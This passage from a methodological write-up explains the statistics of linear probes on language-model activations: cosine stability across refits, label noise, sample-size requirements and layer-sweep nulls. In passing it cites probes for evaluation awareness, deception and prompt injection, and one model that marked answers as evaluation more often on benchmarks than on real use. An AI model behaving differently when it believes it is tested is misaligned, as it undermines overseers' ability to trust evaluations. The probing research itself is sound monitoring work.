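Even if the true directions are identical, the observed cosine will be only about $\sqrt{r_A r_B}$. With agreements of 0.33 and 0.83, this ceiling is 0.52. Dividing an observed cosine of 0.40 by this ceiling gives an estimated true cosine of about 0.77.

The same reasoning applies to the average angle of 68 degrees (a cosine of 0.37) that Noël found between directions fitted with different ways of announcing a test or ordinary use. This angle is evidence that the wording changes the direction only if independent refits with the same wording have a higher cosine with each other.

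The ceiling applies when the two fits have independent errors. If the fits share examples, they also share some sampling error, and the cosine can exceed the ceiling.

### Weighting the cosine by the data's covariance

Because the plain cosine also counts dimensions that hardly affect the scores, it can understate how similar two probes are. The covariance-weighted cosine, also called the Mahalanobis cosine, corrects for this:

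$$\cos_\Sigma(u, v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma\, v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma\, u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma\, v}} .$$

If $\Sigma$ is the total covariance of a set of activations, with both classes pooled, this is the correlation between the two directions' scores on those activations.

We can see the difference by adding low-variance dimensions to the example with a separation of 2, 100 dimensions and 100 examples per class. Suppose another 3,996 dimensions have a within-class variance of 0.05 and the same mean in both classes.

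| | 100 dimensions | With 3,996 low-variance dimensions added |
|---|---|---|
| Heldout AUC | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Plain cosine between two fits | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Covariance-weighted cosine between two fits | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The extra dimensions reduce the plain cosine by two fifths because the squared length of the error in the fitted difference is proportional to the sum of the variances, and thousands of small variances add up. They leave the AUC almost unchanged because their effect on the scores depends on the sum of the squared variances, which stays small.

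Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte tested how well the plain and covariance-weighted cosines predict AUC when a probe fitted on one dataset scores another. They compared the probe with a reference probe fitted on half of the second dataset, and measured AUC on the other half. Across ten truthfulness datasets in Llama-3.3-70B, a linear fit on the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUC ($R^2 = 0.98$), and a fit on the plain cosine explained 44%. The weighted cosine also did better at other layers, in two smaller models and on other kinds of data, with $R^2$ never below 0.93. On general language benchmarks, the plain cosine had an $R^2$ of 0.06. Ying and colleagues had already reported an $R^2$ of 0.98 for the weighted cosine and 0.56 for the plain one in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*.

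The line is nearly straight because the AUC and the weighted cosine level off in similar ways as the probe's separation grows. If the reference probe separates the classes extremely well, the weighted cosine is approximately

$$\cos_\Sigma \approx \frac{\text{SNR}}{\sqrt{4 + \text{SNR}^2}} .$$

For separations of 1, 2 and 4, this gives $\cos_\Sigma$ values of 0.45, 0.71 and 0.89. The line $0.5 + 0.56\cos_\Sigma$ then predicts AUCs of 0.75, 0.90 and 1.00, close to the exact values of 0.76, 0.92 and 1.00.

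The close fit is less surprising given that the weighted cosine has the same formula as the correlation between a probe's scores and the labels when the classes are equally common. Each reference probe had thousands of dimensions and at most about 2,000 fitting examples, so it could reproduce the labels of those examples almost perfectly. Correlating another probe's scores with the reference probe's scores is therefore nearly the same as correlating them with the labels. A researcher who has the labels could compute the AUC directly, so the weighted cosine is more useful for comparing directions than for predicting performance.

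The relationship also breaks down under several conditions that Ying and colleagues identified:

| Change | $R^2$ of the straight line | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Within-class covariance instead of total covariance | 0.83 | Truthfulness activations |
| Difference of means as the reference direction | 0.79 | Truthfulness activations |
| Variance of each coordinate only, ignoring correlations | 0.44 | Truthfulness activations |
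| Best possible separations between 0.1 and 2 | 0.67 | Simulated |
| Positive class making up between 0.4% and 50% of examples | 0.84 | Simulated |

A direction can closely match the best one and still have a weak AUC if the best possible separation is small. The covariance-weighted cosine between the fitted direction and the best one is 0.30 in the unstable example and 0.98 in the stable one, though both have an AUC of 0.62. A researcher therefore can't infer stability from AUC alone, despite the near-perfect line in the truthfulness data. In that study, probes fitted and tested on the same dataset always had AUCs above 0.95, so the data included no states that were hard to read.

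The weighted cosine also works for split-half comparisons, with the covariance taken from a third set of examples. It is the right measure for a claim that a probe ranks examples consistently. A claim about a particular vector, such as that adding it to the activations changes the model's behaviour, also requires a high plain cosine, because the researcher adds all of the vector's components, including those that hardly affect the scores.

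### Stability measured across refits

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* fits each of 150 probes, covering 25 tasks, three layers and two models, five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and records the cosine between the two least similar fits. For the weights of penalised logistic regression, the median cosine was 0.82 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B. For the difference of means, it was 0.99 in both models.

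These figures overstate how well independent fits would agree, because any two of the five fits share three quarters of their data. The shared questions contribute the same sampling error to both. In the simple model, the expected cosine between such overlapping fits is

$$\tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,c^2 ,$$

so even a direction that consists of nothing but sampling error would score 0.75. Solving for $c^2$ turns 0.82 and 0.84 into about 0.28 and 0.36, and 0.99 into about 0.96. The estimates for the weights are rough, since the formula describes averages and not logistic regression, and using the least similar of ten pairs makes them somewhat pessimistic. Still, the class-mean differences look stable by this calculation, and the weights much less so.

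One reason for the gap is that correcting for covariance adds its own sampling error. Wang and Jiang show that estimating the covariance for an unregularised Fisher discriminant multiplies the separation by a further $\sqrt{1 - d/(2n)}$. With a true separation of 2, 4,096 dimensions and 2,500 examples per class, this lowers the AUC from 0.85 to 0.67. If the true within-class variance is equal in all directions, so no correction is needed, estimating the covariance also lowers the cosine between two fits from 0.55 to 0.10. Adding a penalty reduces this effect.

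The reasoning probes performed consistently despite their less stable weights. Their average AUCs were 0.84 and 0.80, and a probe's AUC typically had a standard deviation of only 0.011 across folds. One would expect this if the weights disagreed mostly in dimensions that have little effect on the scores.

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, give another example of how shared data can mislead. They studied a small puzzle-solving network, not a language model. They fitted probes with five random seeds, which changed the examples used for fitting. On Sudoku, probes for whether a digit breaks the rule for its row, column or box had cosines of about 0.95 with one another, but probes for the *same* rule had cosines of only about 0.71 across seeds. Since different rules shouldn't have more similar directions than a single rule does, probes fitted with the same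 seed probably share sampling error, which raises the cosines between rules. The directions may still be closely related, but comparing them across seeds would be a fairer test.

On mazes, some probes scored well without recovering a consistent direction. In one of the network's two internal states, probes for five properties of a cell, such as being a dead end or lying near the start, were 78% to 85% accurate. Their cosines across seeds were only 0.02 to 0.19, while random directions average 0.035 in absolute value. These are accuracies, not AUCs, and Rodrigues and Kang don't list the accuracy of always guessing the more common class, so some of the probes may have detected very little. They also used plain cosines, which can be low even when the probes' scores agree. In the other internal state, probes for path corners and for dead ends were almost equally accurate, at 88% and 90%, but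 their cosines across seeds were 0.81 and 0.22.

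## Other causes of a weak AUC and how to tell them apart

Problems with the experiment can also cause a weak heldout AUC. The sample may be too small, the labels may be wrong, most of the positive examples may lack the state, or the code may have saved the wrong activations. Any of these can produce an AUC of 0.55, so the AUC alone isn't enough to identify the cause. But each cause has other signs and its own test.

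### Software faults

Software faults are worth ruling out first because checking for them takes minutes. For many models, the input should begin with a special start token. The template that formats a conversation for a chat model often inserts this token, and tokenising the formatted text then adds a second one. Yen found this fault when he applied his conflict probe to a Mistral model. With the duplicate token, the AUC was 0.534 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.59), which looks like an ordinary null result. Removing the duplicate changed both the selected layer and the AUC. Yen didn't interpret the new AUC because he hadn't computed random-direction nulls for Mistral.

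The code may also save the wrong vector. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, describes two cases. In Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, each block returns its own output and the incoming residual stream separately, so saving only the stream gives the activation from one block earlier. The difference is 31% of the activation's length in the middle of the network and over 90% at either end. For some transformers, a widely used library applies the model's final normalisation only to the last activation it returns. This happened at Yen's layer 28, where the average activation length was 273, compared with 393 at layer 27.

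An AUC that stays near 0.5 at every layer, or changes abruptly at a single layer, is a reason to inspect the code. Decoding the tokens of one example shows whether any are duplicated or missing. To check the activations, a researcher can subtract one layer's activation from the next layer's and compare the difference with the output added between them.

### Too few fitting examples

With too few fitting examples, the training AUC is close to 1 while the heldout AUC is much lower and rises as examples are added. To check for this, you can fit the direction on increasingly large subsets of the fitting data, score the same heldout set each time, and plot a learning curve of heldout AUC against the number of fitting examples. If the curve has levelled off, more data of the same kind won't help much.

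A curve can look level while it is still rising slowly. Hai and Li measured the gap between training and heldout AUC for probes of social attributes such as gender. With a weak penalty ($C = 1$), the training AUC stayed near 1, and at the rate they measured, a tenfold increase in data would have closed only 13% to 24% of the gap. With a stronger penalty ($C = 0.01$), it would have closed about half, though part of that may be due to a fall in training AUC. Repeating the curve with a stronger penalty is therefore worthwhile before concluding that it has levelled off. The relation between dimensions and sample size in the previous section gives a rough idea of how far the curve might still rise.

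### A state present in only some examples

Labels often describe what a researcher did to the model, such as giving it a sad system prompt, which may produce the intended state in only some cases. Hai and Li calculated how much this lowers the AUC. They assume that a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples in each class carries the signal, and that these examples form two normally distributed clusters with separation $s$. The remaining examples lie halfway between the clusters, whatever their label.

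In a random pair of a positive and a negative, both carry the signal with probability $\alpha^2$, and their scores are then $s$ apart on average. Exactly one carries it with probability $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$, and the scores are then $s/2$ apart. If neither does, the comparison is a coin toss. The highest AUC that any probe can reach is therefore

$$\text{AUC}_{\max} = \alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt{2}}\right) + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2} .$$

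For a separation of 2 and $\alpha = 0.3$, this is

$$0.09 \times 0.921 + 0.42 \times 0.760 + 0.49 \times 0.5 \approx 0.65 .$$

If every example carried the signal, the ceiling would be 0.92. Neither more data nor a nonlinear probe can raise the ceiling of 0.65, because under these assumptions the best linear score already ranks the examples as well as possible.

For many internal states a different version is more realistic: no negative is in the state, and only a fraction $\alpha$ of the positives are. The other positives look like negatives, and the ceiling is

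$$\text{AUC}_{\max} = \alpha\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right) + \frac{1-\alpha}{2} ,$$

which is 0.63 in the same example. Even a perfectly separable state would reach only 0.65.

Hai and Li tested their law on six models and four attributes. When every sentence named the attribute (with "man" or "woman", for instance), the AUC was 1.000 in all 24 combinations. When 30% of sentences named it and the rest used neutral words such as "person", the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, below the predicted ceiling of 0.755. Over nine values of $\alpha$, the median prediction error was 0.015. These results confirm the effect of $\alpha$ more than that of $s$, because the measured separations were between 8 and 40, where the formula hardly depends on $s$. The evidence for separations near 2 comes from simulated data.

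The halfway assumption can also fail. A gender probe, fitted only on sentences that named a gender, separated neutral sentences about male-dominated occupations from those about female-dominated ones with AUCs of 0.69 to 0.87. In texts where such stereotypes correlate with the label, the AUC can stay well above 0.5 even as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

When the state is present in only some positives, a minority of them score far above the negatives and the rest overlap with the negatives. A researcher can test for this by keeping only the positives with independent evidence of the state, such as a matching change in the model's behaviour, and checking whether the AUC rises by about as much as the formula predicts. The evidence can't be the probe score itself, because selecting high-scoring positives would raise the AUC in any dataset.

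### Wrong labels

Wrong labels have a similar effect. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon_+$ of the labelled positives are really negatives, a fraction $\varepsilon_-$ of the labelled negatives are really positives, and the errors are unrelated to the probe's score within each true class. Then

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{observed}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \left(1 - \varepsilon_+ - \varepsilon_-\right)\left(\text{AUC}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

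If 20% of the labels in each class are wrong, a true AUC of 0.92 becomes 0.75.

Label errors that follow some feature of the text can raise the AUC instead. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested probes that predict whether a model has written a correct conclusion. A keyword-matching rule labelled 15.7% of the answers correct, but two independent language-model judges accepted only 5.5%. At least 65% of the rule's positives were therefore wrong, and by the formula even a perfect detector of correctness could reach an AUC of at most 0.68 against the keyword labels. The probes reached 0.856. If the same error rate holds for the answers used to compute that AUC, much of it must come from features that influenced the rule, such as the form of the answer. A classifier given only ten visible features, including length and completeness, reached 0.870, slightly higher than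 the probes.

The heldout examples whose scores disagree most with their labels are a good place to look for labeling errors, but correcting only those would bias the AUC upwards. A fair test is to relabel a random sample without looking at the scores, ideally with two judges, and recompute the AUC.

### How many heldout examples a null result needs

With a small heldout set, the AUC of a real signal may not differ reliably from 0.5. Hai and Li turn this into a sample-size calculation. For a one-sided test at level $\delta$ that should detect the signal with probability $1-\gamma$, and equally large classes, the total number of heldout examples has to be at least

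$$n = \frac{\left(z_{1-\delta} + z_{1-\gamma}\right)^2}{3\left(\text{AUC}_{\max} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2},$$

where $z_q$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $q$. For a 5% test with 80% power, the two values are 1.645 and 0.842. In the example with a separation of 2 and $\alpha = 0.3$, the AUC exceeds 0.5 by 0.147, so

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2}{3 \times 0.147^2} \approx 96,$$

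or 48 per class. Cross-validated scores require about 190 examples, because the null standard deviation is up to 1.4 times larger.

| Fraction $\alpha$ carrying the signal | Ceiling at separation 2 | Ceiling for perfectly separable clusters | Heldout examples needed at separation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 38 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 96 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 790 |
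| 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 3,100 |

Solving for $\alpha$ instead of $n$ gives the smallest fraction that a heldout set can detect, which Hai and Li call the detectability threshold. When $\alpha$ is small and the separation moderate, it is approximately

$$\alpha^* \approx \frac{2.05\left(z_{1-\delta} + z_{1-\gamma}\right)}{s\sqrt{n}} .$$

With 100 heldout examples and a separation of 2, the threshold is 0.25 by the approximation and 0.29 by the exact calculation. Below the threshold, a null result is uninformative because the test would often miss the signal even with the best possible direction. Halving the threshold takes four times as many examples. Increasing the separation helps only up to a point, since with 100 examples even a perfectly separable signal has to be present in about 16% of them to be detected reliably.

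Before fitting, a researcher using Hai and Li's rule for telling "absent" from "underpowered" chooses the smallest separation that would matter, estimates $\alpha$, and calculates $n$. If the heldout set is smaller than $n$, the conclusion is "underpowered" for that separation and $\alpha$. If it is large enough and the AUC is still not significant, the researcher can report no linear signal of at least that size.

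The rule's calculation uses the AUC of the best possible direction, but a fitted direction does worse. In Hai and Li's simulations, $\alpha$ had to be 2 to 2.5 times the threshold before their fitted probes detected the signal half the time, which corresponds to four to six times as many examples. A safer calculation replaces $\text{AUC}_{\max}$ with the AUC that a fitted direction would have at the available sample size. For the earlier case of a separation of 2 in 4,096 equally noisy dimensions, with 100 fitting examples per class, that AUC is 0.62, so the test needs about 144 heldout examples instead of 12.

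### Wrong positions and shifted data

If a state is readable at only a few token positions, averaging over many tokens can hide it. If the state shifts the activation at only one of 64 tokens, averaging divides the shift by 64 but independent noise by only 8. A separation of 2 standard deviations at that token becomes 0.25, and the AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.57. The loss is larger if the noise is positively correlated across tokens. If the AUC changes sharply between neighbouring positions, the choice of position is a likely cause. This can be tested by refitting the probe at several positions and choosing among them on data outside the final heldout set.

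A shift between the fitting and heldout data is easier to recognize, because the probe does well on heldout examples from its own dataset and poorly on another. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for unsafe requests had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on the dataset used for fitting, and 0.67 to 0.84 on requests that other researchers had written by a different method. The AUC of a classifier based only on the words also fell, from 0.73 to 0.64, so the new requests were harder for both the probes and the classifier.

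A researcher can check whether the state is still readable in the new data by fitting a second probe on that data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues applied their trivia-based correctness direction to GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and obtained AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.60 across six models. Adding trivia questions to the fitting data didn't help at any sample size. But directions fitted on each dataset's own questions, including GSM8K's, did reasonably well on held-out questions from the same dataset. So the models' activations do predict success on GSM8K, but along a different direction from the one fitted on trivia.

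Distribution shift can also come from a confound that correlates with the label in the fitting data but is balanced in the heldout data. Hai and Li created such a correlation between gender labels and sentence type, and the heldout AUC fell from 0.699 to 0.615 at the strongest correlation they tried. They drew only one sample at each strength, so the size of the drop is a rough estimate.

### Several directions or a curve

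The AUC can also be weak because a single direction can't fully capture the state. Suppose half the positives lie 2 standard deviations from the negatives along one axis, and the other half lie equally far along a perpendicular axis. The best single direction runs diagonally between the axes, and each half is $2/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$ standard deviations from the negatives along it. This direction has an AUC of 0.84, while a separate direction for each half would give 0.92. With four such groups, each on its own perpendicular axis, the best single direction's AUC drops to 0.76.

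A linear probe fails completely if the positives lie at both ends of one axis and the negatives in the middle. With half the positives at +2 and half at −2, every linear score has an AUC of 0.5, but distance from the middle has an AUC of 0.86. A small neural network with one hidden layer can learn the distance rule. If the network clearly beats the linear probe on the same splits, the state is readable but not along one direction.

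Nonlinear probes have rarely helped much where researchers have compared them:

- In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), the AUCs of a small network and a linear probe differed by at most 0.01 in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.
- For correct medical answers, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* reports average AUCs of 0.763 for a small network and 0.741 for a linear probe. The confidence intervals were disjoint in only one of 16 comparisons.
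- Dong and colleagues obtained AUCs of 0.948 to 0.972 with linear probes for prompt injection, and 0.892 to 0.947 with a small network.
- In Hai and Li's 72 settings, with 300 examples in each, the median change was −0.015 for a small network and −0.068 for a kernel method. The network gained more than 0.005 in four settings, and 0.035 at most.

With few examples, a nonlinear probe's extra flexibility mainly adds sampling error, so its failure to beat a linear probe is weak evidence that the signal is linear. Comparisons of the two also mostly use labels that linear probes already predict well, which leaves little room for improvement. In *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, Kim and Lee (2025) used probes to identify which of five languages a sentence was in. Nonlinear probes were more accurate than linear ones by an average of 0.58 percentage points over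 268 layers of six models. Nearly all of this gain came from GPT-OSS-20B, where it averaged 4.5 points. In that model, the gain was 8.5 points for Chinese, the language the linear probe recognised least well.

Another way to look for several directions is to fit linear probes on the first $k$ principal components, the axes along which activations vary most. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) does this for values of $k$ from 1 to 50. An AUC that climbs gradually with $k$ could come from either a state spread over several directions or a single direction made up of small parts of many components.

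Removing a probe's fitted direction and refitting can show that the information is still linearly readable, but not that reading it takes more than one direction. Jiang ran this test in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. In 58 of 60 runs, the refitted probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of its original value, so the information was still linearly readable without the removed direction. If the removed weights differ from the difference of means, part of that difference remains, and a new probe can use it.

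### AUCs well below 0.5

An AUC of 0.47 usually reflects sampling error. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues note that a weak signal can produce values slightly below 0.5 for this reason. Larger departures have several possible causes:

- **Reversed scores.** A confidence score is naturally high for correct answers, so it has to change sign when errors are the positive class. Goel and colleagues fixed the sign of their comparison scores in advance to rule this out.
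- **Pair leakage.** Splitting up matched examples with opposite labels had this effect in Yen's question-answering data.
- **Uneven folds.** A fold with many heldout positives leaves fewer for fitting, so the probe's offset is lower and all scores in that fold tend to be lower. Pooling scores across folds then puts many positives too low. Folds with equal class proportions prevent this.
- **A reversed relationship.** Whatever the direction detects accompanies the positive class in the fitting data and the negative class in the heldout data.

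In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' results, a text classifier fitted on trivia questions predicted one model's success on arithmetic with an AUC of 0.337, which is likely an example of a reversed relationship. Sampling error is an unlikely explanation, since the test used about 6,000 arithmetic problems. Some feature of the wording probably goes with wrong answers in trivia but right answers in arithmetic.

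Labels can push the AUC below 0.5 even when the direction is correct. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model that marked 5.0% of its answers to harmful benchmark requests as evaluation, compared with 14.8% of its answers to real user messages. If the mark measured the state perfectly and a researcher labelled the benchmark requests positive, a perfect probe of the state would have an AUC of about 0.45.

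A reversed sign is a finding if the researcher fixed the orientation before seeing the heldout labels, ruled out leakage, and found that the AUC was below the range for both shuffled labels and random directions. The lowest AUCs of Yen's transferred probe, around 0.2, were significantly below chance when compared with shuffled labels but not when compared with random directions. An AUC of 0.2 would have been much more informative in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, where random directions stayed close to 0.5. Even then, the reversal should recur in new data. Yen withdrew an AUC of 0.397 for Mistral, from an earlier run of his pipeline, when it didn't reproduce.

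Reporting the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC hides all of this and biases the result upward. With 50 heldout examples per class and no signal, the larger value averages about 0.55 rather than 0.5.

### Positive controls and the final checks

A positive control runs the same procedure on a state that is known to be readable, and the language of a sentence is a good choice. Kim and Lee read it from the final token, and their probes' average accuracy rose from about 20% (chance) before the first layer to at least 93% after it in every model. English and Spanish are safer than Chinese, which was harder to recognise in several models. If a probe can't tell English from Spanish at the positions under study, something is wrong with the code or the data.

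The control has to cover each model and layer that the null result concerns. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether removing a direction from the activations harms a model's prediction of a particular word. As a control, it removed directions chosen for their influence on that word. The test detected 79% and 100% of them at two layers of one model, but only 55% and 7% at two layers of a larger one. A null result at the layer with 7% would have been uninformative, because the test missed nearly all the directions known to have an influence there.

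An easy control doesn't show that the procedure could find a weak signal. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of emotion in audio, found no effect in individual participants, although its positive controls passed. A later power calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect. Researchers can make a language control harder by giving some examples random labels. If 70% have random labels, a perfect language probe would have an AUC of 0.65, so the control tests whether the procedure can detect an effect of that size.

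Before writing that no stable linear direction was found, a researcher should complete these checks:

1. Inspect the tokens and activations of a few examples.
2. Run an easy and a weakened positive control with the same positions, layers and sample sizes as the main experiment.
3. Confirm that the learning curve has levelled off, including with a stronger penalty.
4. Relabel a random sample and estimate how many positives are really in the state.
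5. Calculate the required number of heldout examples for the smallest separation of interest, and confirm that the heldout set is large enough.
6. Fit the probe within the heldout population, at several token positions and at every layer.
7. Compare a small nonlinear probe on the same splits.
8. Measure split-half agreement, to rule out a stable direction that separates the classes poorly.

The conclusion should state the limits of the search, for example that the tested positions and layers had no linear signal with a separation of at least 2 in at least 30% of examples. If the heldout set is too small or the weakened control fails, the conclusion should be that the experiment was underpowered.

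## Sweeping the layers and reading the curve

Fitting a probe at every layer gives several dozen AUCs instead of one. Researchers use the curve of AUC against layer to pick a layer and to draw conclusions about where in the network a state arises. Picking the highest of many AUCs biases the result upwards, and the layer where a probe can detect a state may not be the layer that computes it.

### The procedure

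1. Run the model once on each text. Store the activation at the chosen token position after every layer, along with the token embedding that enters the first layer. For 1,000 texts and a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, this takes about 270 megabytes at 16-bit precision.
2. Divide the texts into fitting, validation and final sets, keeping groups together. Use the same division at every layer, so that differences between layers don't come from different examples.
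3. Fit one probe per layer with the same estimator. Choose the scaling and the penalty separately at each layer, within the fitting set, because the variance of the activations changes with depth.
4. Score the validation set and plot its AUC against the layer, with a bootstrap interval at each point.
5. Choose the layer from this curve.
6. Score the final set once with the probe from that layer, and report this AUC as the main result.

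Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues followed this order. They set aside 10,000 trivia questions to choose the layer, and measured the correctness direction on other trivia questions and other datasets. They sampled every second layer in the smaller models and every fourth in the larger ones. A coarse grid loses little if the curve is smooth, but it can miss a narrow peak.

The AUCs at different layers come from the same examples, so overlapping intervals don't show that two layers perform equally well. To compare two layers, a researcher can resample the examples, compute both AUCs on each resample, and look at the distribution of the difference. For Yen's claims about altered years, the AUC was 0.98 at layer 28 and 0.53 at layer 22, and the interval for the difference was 0.35 to 0.55.

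### Layer numbers and the last stored state

Papers number layers differently. Yen's software library returns a list of activations in which index 0 is the token embedding and index 1 is the first layer's output. Li and colleagues and Sadeghi and Becker call the first layer's output "layer 0", so Sadeghi and Becker's layer 14 is index 15 in the library's list. Relative depths are ambiguous for the same reason. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) place layer 23 of Mistral-7B at 75% depth in one passage and 72% in another, depending on whether they count from zero. An error of one layer rarely matters where the AUC curve is flat, but it can matter near the first or last layer, or when reusing a published direction.

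The last entry in the library's list needs more care, because in many models it follows the final normalisation, as Yen's layer 28 does. The usual form of normalisation, RMSNorm, replaces each coordinate $h_i$ with

$$\tilde h_i = g_i\, \frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j h_j^2}},$$

where $g_i$ is a learned constant for that coordinate. A refitted linear probe can compensate for the constants, but it can't undo the division, because each activation has its own length. Suppose one example has a score of 2 and a length of 4, and another has a score of 1.5 and a length of 2. Dividing by length gives 0.5 and 0.75, which reverses their order.

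Miglani and colleagues measured the effect of normalisation on their correctness probes for diffusion language models. At the last layer, it raised the AUC from 0.684 to 0.698 in LLaDA-flash and from 0.609 to 0.633 in Stable-DiffCoder. In DiffuCoder, where they normalised the average over tokens instead of each token, it lowered the AUC from 0.838 to 0.816. Changes of this size don't create or remove a strong signal, but they can change which of two similar layers has the higher AUC.

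The simplest remedy is to save the last layer's output before the normalisation. If that isn't possible, the last point shouldn't count towards the peak or the trend. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 and finds that tuning changes the later layers more. But in the 27-billion-parameter model, the late rise depends on the final layer, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

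### How high the best layer gets by chance

With 50 heldout examples per class, the AUC of a probe that detects nothing has a standard deviation of 0.058. The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 32 independent layers would therefore have an average AUC of

$$0.5 + 2.07 \times 0.058 \approx 0.62 .$$

In 5% of such sweeps the best layer would exceed 0.67, while the corresponding threshold for a single layer fixed in advance is 0.595.

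Real layers aren't independent, because the residual stream carries most of each activation into the next layer and every layer's probe is evaluated on the same examples with the same labels. If the probe at layer 15 scores well by chance, the one at layer 16 usually will too, so a sweep has fewer independent chances of producing a high score than it has layers. If the chance AUCs of every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.8, the average best AUC would be $0.5 + \sqrt{1-0.8} \times 2.07 \times 0.058 \approx 0.55$. The actual correlation depends on the model, the texts and the estimator, so researchers have to measure the effect in their own setup.

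Picking the best layer also inflates the AUC when the signal is real. Suppose eight layers all have a true AUC of 0.80. With 50 examples per class, each measured AUC has a standard deviation of about 0.045, and the highest of the eight averages 0.86 if the measurements are independent, or 0.83 if their correlation is 0.8. With 500 examples per class, the average inflation shrinks to 0.02 or less.

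### Repeating the whole sweep on shuffled labels

To test whether the best AUC beats chance, a researcher can repeat the entire sweep with shuffled labels and keep only the maximum from each repetition. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, applied this to pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". His truth axis is the dominant direction of the differences between the two activations in each pair. The labels only determine which end of the axis counts as true. The test has four steps:

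1. Compute the heldout AUC at every layer and record the maximum, $A_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Swap "true" and "false" at random within each pair, using the same swaps at every layer.
3. Repeat the fitting and scoring at every layer, and record the new maximum.
4. Do this many times, and compute the p-value from the number of shuffled maxima that reach $A_{\text{obs}}$, as for a single layer.

Using the same swaps at every layer preserves the correlation between layers, so the test requires no assumption about how the layers are correlated. With 45 pairs of well-known facts, the best layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B had an AUC of 0.938. The maxima from 200 shuffled sweeps averaged 0.588, and 95% were below 0.664. None reached 0.938, so $p = 1/201 \approx 0.005$. If the layers were independent, the average maximum would have been about 0.62 for a sample of this size. Correlation between layers probably explains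 part of the difference, though the paired labels and the cross-validation also affect it.

The 95th percentile of the maxima is a threshold for the whole curve. If no layer carries any signal, the curve exceeds it at one or more layers only 5% of the time. The threshold depends on the sample, so one study's threshold doesn't apply to another. On 250 pairs from two harder datasets, Vicidomini's best AUC was only 0.638, yet it also exceeded all 200 shuffled maxima. With 45 pairs, the same AUC would have been below the threshold.

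Correcting each layer's own p-value with Holm's method takes more computation than the maximum test. With 29 layers, the smallest p-value must be 0.0017 or less for any layer to be significant at the 0.05 level, which takes at least 579 shuffles. The maximum test can reach 0.05 with 19 shuffles, although a precise p-value takes a few hundred. Holm's method also doesn't account for the correlation between layers, so it is stricter than necessary.

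As with a single layer, each shuffle of the labels should include refitting the probes. Miglani and colleagues repeated only the choice of layer, so their null distribution accounts for layer selection but not for the labels' effect on the probes.

### Nested cross-validation for the layer

The maximum test shows whether a signal exists, but it doesn't correct the AUC of the selected layer. That requires data that wasn't used to choose the layer. If the dataset is too small for a separate final set, a researcher can use nested cross-validation and choose the layer in the inner folds, along with the penalty.

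The selected layer may differ between outer folds, so the average AUC describes the whole procedure, including layer selection, rather than any particular layer. The selected layers are also worth reporting, because if they are 12, 19, 14, 22 and 15 across five folds, you can't tell from the data where the AUC peaks.

Cho and colleagues checked the size of the bias for probes that distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question. With three inner and five outer folds, they report a bias of +0.005 for Qwen2-7B and −0.026 for GPT-2-Large. Selection can only make an AUC too high on average, so at least one of these differences must come from something else, such as the division into folds or the smaller fitting sets. The check suggests that selection inflated these AUCs only slightly, but it can't measure a bias of a few thousandths.

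A small bias is plausible for Cho and colleagues, who had 640 to 1,280 examples per dataset and AUCs of 0.80 to 0.97. The same check could give a very different result with 100 examples and an AUC of 0.65. They also state that choosing the layer by its AUC on heldout folds prevents leakage. This avoids choosing a layer based on overfitted training scores, but the AUC is still optimistic when it comes from the same folds used to choose the layer.

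### How well the data locate a peak

A layer sweep can give a good estimate of the peak AUC but a poor estimate of the layer where it occurs. Miglani and colleagues first reported a best layer for each of six diffusion models. When they later reconstructed the full curves, the peak was at a different layer in five of the six, though the range of peak AUCs had hardly changed, from 0.67–0.81 to 0.68–0.82. They treated the final normalisation differently in the two sets of results, which may explain some of the movement. But on a broad, flat curve, a small change in the data or the processing can move the maximum by many layers.

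Dong and colleagues give a similar example with probes for prompt injection in Qwen3-8B. They report layer 25 for a probe fitted on English data and layer 34 for one fitted on English and Chinese together. On English test data, the two probes had almost the same AUC, 0.975 and 0.972.

The position of the peak also depends on the estimator. The three estimators that Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared peaked at layers 14, 20 and 26 of Llama-3.1-8B with the same labels, so none of these is the one layer at which the model represents which instruction it will follow.

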